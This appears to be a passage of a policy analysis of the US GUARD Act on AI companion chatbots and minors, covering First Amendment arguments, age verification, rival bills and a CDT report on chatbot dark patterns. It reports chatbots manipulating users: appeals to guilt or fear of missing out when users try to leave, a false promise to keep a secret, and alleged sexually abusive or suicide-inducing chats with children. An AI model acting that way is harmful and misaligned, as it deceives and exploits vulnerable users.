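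The bill would require every AI chatbot to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and to remind users regularly that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. Each violation could cost up to $250,000. The bill would also make it a crime, punishable by a fine of up to the same amount, for companies to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to kill or injure themselves.

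Supporters say chatbots are already hurting children. When Representative Foushee's office (2026) announced a matching House bill, it quoted Haley McNamara of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, who said chatbots had held sexually abusive conversations with children and coerced some into suicide. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, from Senator Hawley's office (2026), parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the committee vote.

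### "42", with and without encouragement

Branum's main objection was that the bill regulates emotionally supportive speech. She compared a chatbot that answers a question with "42" to one that gives the same answer and adds encouragement. If the law treats the two chatbots differently, it does so because of the encouragement.

That matters because US courts are much more suspicious of laws that depend on the content of speech. Such a law normally has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) similarly argues that the bill is not content-neutral and would probably fail in court.

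Whether the example works depends on which text it is tested against. The 2025 text covered any chatbot that gave human-like responses and was designed to encourage or facilitate simulated "interpersonal or emotional interaction", friendship, companionship or therapy. Under the 2026 text, a chatbot must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction", and it must also do at least one of the following:

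- persistently suggest affection for the user or attachment to them
- engage in interactions in which the user discloses emotions
- keep up a persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

Suppose a 15-year-old uses a general-purpose chatbot for maths homework. The table shows how each text would probably classify the chatbot, depending on how it regularly answered.

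| The chatbot's usual answer | AI companion under the 2025 text? | AI companion under the 2026 text? |
|---|---|---|
| "42" and nothing else | No | No |
| "42" and praise for the student's work | Probably | Probably not, since praise for a sum is not affection or attachment |
| "42" and reassurance, after the student admits to being scared of failing | Probably | Possibly, because the student has disclosed an emotion |
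| "42" and praise from a cartoon tutor that always stays in character | Probably | Possibly, if a court thinks the praise simulates emotional interaction |

The rewrite therefore deals with the simplest form of Branum's example, but not with close variations. The student's fear is the harder case, because the wording on emotional disclosures doesn't require them to be frequent or the chatbot's replies to be affectionate. A court could narrow that wording by applying "sustained" to emotional interaction as well as relationships, which would protect an occasional kind reply. The bill might not apply at all to a tutor that can discuss only maths, since it exempts some narrow-purpose chatbots.

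The definition also applies to a whole chatbot, not to single messages. If a general-purpose chatbot counted as an AI companion, the company would have to block minors from all of it, including answers as plain as "42". The company might instead make the chatbot colder for everyone. Branum had similarly predicted that platforms would respond to the TAKE IT DOWN Act by deleting lawful posts to avoid trouble with the regulator.

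### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

Branum told the panel that courts had not settled whether the First Amendment protects what chatbots produce. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her teenage son took his own life. He had been talking to a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026).

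In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that a language model's output is speech, though she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. In June CDT and EFF filed an amicus brief urging the court to take users' First Amendment rights seriously. The brief gives the two organisations' view and is not a personal statement by Branum.

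*Garcia* had settled by March 2026, when Lyons (2026) noted in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case had ended without a definitive answer on whether chatbot outputs are protected speech. Lyons thinks many of them are, but no appeals court ruled on the question in the case, and a trial judge's provisional view doesn't bind other courts.

Branum also argued that users have a right to receive information. This argument doesn't require a chatbot to have rights, or even to count as a speaker. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, without deciding what rights the foreign senders had. Similarly, a student could have a right to read a chatbot's answer even if nobody wrote it.

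In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that chatbots get far weaker First Amendment protection than social media. The Supreme Court has called social media "the modern public square", where people speak to each other. Thayer sees chatbots as more like interactive services that respond to one user at a time, and argues that legislatures can therefore require accounts, age checks, parental oversight and transparency. Thayer cites three recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which in 2025 upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages.

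*Paxton* seriously weakens the argument that age checks are always unconstitutional, but it concerned sexual material that states could already keep from children. Branum's example involves encouragement with homework, which a teacher or a book may lawfully offer any child. The Court has also held that minors have substantial First Amendment rights, and in 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to them. The right to receive information doesn't depend on a public square, since people usually read books alone.

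Thayer's list of permissible rules also does not include a ban, so even if he is right about everything on it, the GUARD Act's central provision needs a further justification. The strongest is probably that simulated affection is a product feature, like an unsafe switch, which the government can regulate without targeting any message. *Garcia* left room for that argument. It is more convincing for a chatbot that professes love to a child every night than for one that comforts a nervous student, so the breadth of the definition matters a great deal.

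### Age checks and design rules

Branum objected to age verification on more practical grounds. She said it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others and excludes children who have no documents.

Under the GUARD Act, age-verification errors would mainly affect adults. A 15-year-old could not use an AI companion whether or not they had identification, but a 19-year-old without identification could lose access, as could an adult whom a face scan wrongly judged to be 17. Missing documents would matter more to children under a law that gave different rights to different age groups, because a 16-year-old might then have to prove they were not 12.

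ITIF adds that more accurate methods, such as identity checks, create privacy risks for every user, and that young people can easily get around many other methods. The bill would reduce the privacy risks by letting companies collect only the data they need, requiring them to encrypt it when sending it, and barring them from selling or sharing it. But companies could keep the data for as long as they reasonably needed it to comply with the law, which could be a long time because the checks are repeated.

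Some lawmakers hope to avoid free-speech problems by regulating chatbot design. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for the state's legislators, recommends targeting "design features rather than content". Branum warned that design rules can restrict expression too. Design and content are especially hard to separate in chatbots because so much of their design reaches the user as words. A rule against storing conversations restricts what a company does with data, but a rule against chatbots with a personality restricts fiction, and one against follow-up questions restricts what a chatbot can ask.

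### What Branum would do instead

Branum favoured privacy law, less data collection, more control for users, and optional parental controls. She also wanted states to have room to experiment.

Privacy law could stop the company from storing what the nervous student said about being afraid and using it later to sell a subscription. The student could turn off the encouragement, and a parent could set a time limit. These measures keep the helpful conversation available, but they do less for a teenager who has become attached to a chatbot and doesn't want to turn anything off. They also don't directly address what a chatbot should do when a child talks about suicide, the kind of case that led to the GUARD Act.

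Branum and ITIF differ on state laws. ITIF criticised the GUARD Act for leaving a "patchwork" of them in place. That patchwork could become large. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year. The GUARD Act would preserve state laws that protect users at least as well as it does, so a state could be stricter but could not test parental consent as an alternative to the federal ban. A broader Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

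A few weeks before the panel, CDT had published its own ideas for chatbot companies in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026). The report describes 37 "dark patterns", deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or wellbeing. Branum is one of nine people credited with contributions but is not an author, and the report doesn't specify what she contributed.

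The researchers reviewed existing lists of dark patterns from websites, games and social media, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. They sorted the patterns into five areas: misuse of data, misleading information, tactics that prolong use, false emotional connection, and pressure to spend money. When they told Meta's chatbot that they had a secret, it promised not to tell a soul, although company staff may be able to read such chats. Replika, a companion app, rewards people for logging in every day.

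The report cites a study by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that companion chatbots appealed to guilt or the fear of missing out 37% of the time when users tried to end a conversation. These tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

The list is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence, for example, that companies were targeting users at vulnerable moments, and they warned that their test conversations might produce different answers if repeated. They also accepted that some users want a chatbot with a personality, and that chatbots may reduce loneliness for some people even though heavy use may increase it.

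Their recommendations fit well with Branum's preferences. Companies should collect only the data they need, make it easy to delete, let conversations end naturally and show people how much time they spend. Another recommendation is a setting, possibly on by default, that removes a chatbot's social and emotional layers, so that it would answer "42" without adding encouragement. A company could offer this setting voluntarily without contradicting Branum's position, because the First Amendment restricts the government and the user can still choose. If Congress made the setting compulsory, her objection to design rules would apply.

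### The bills in December 2026

The GUARD Act had not become law by early December 2026. In September, *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, a page supporting the bill, still described it as awaiting action by the full Senate, and a news search found no floor vote since. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

It also has several rivals:

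- **CHATBOT Act.** Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced this bill in April. It would require parental controls that vary by age, along with parental consent and more openness from platforms, as Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* explains. EFF's Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to imposing the same approach on every household. Branum's preference for optional controls points the same way.
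- **SAFE KIDS Act.** Curtis and Schiff announced this one a week after the ITIF panel. It would set federal rules on child safety, privacy and parents' powers, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
- **The Kim–Husted bill.** In July Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on romantic conversations with minors, News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots for* (2026) reported. The bill targets specific behaviour, so it could leave a child free to use a chatbot that the GUARD Act would close to them.
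- **Youth AI Privacy Act.** The Senate Commerce Committee advanced Ed Markey's bill after removing people's right to sue under it, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act*. Its focus on data is probably the closest of the four to what Branum favours.

In August the Commerce Committee advanced four child safety proposals, some of which cover chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, they conflict with a package that the House has already passed and several senators call "toothless".

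The day before the committee met, CDT sent it a letter calling for comprehensive consumer privacy legislation and for free expression online for adults and children, according to the CADE Project's *Center for Democracy & Technology urges Senators to rethink approach to children's* (2026). The letter is consistent with what Branum said in June, but it is CDT's statement. Web and news searches under her name found no later comment on AI legislation, though they could have missed one.
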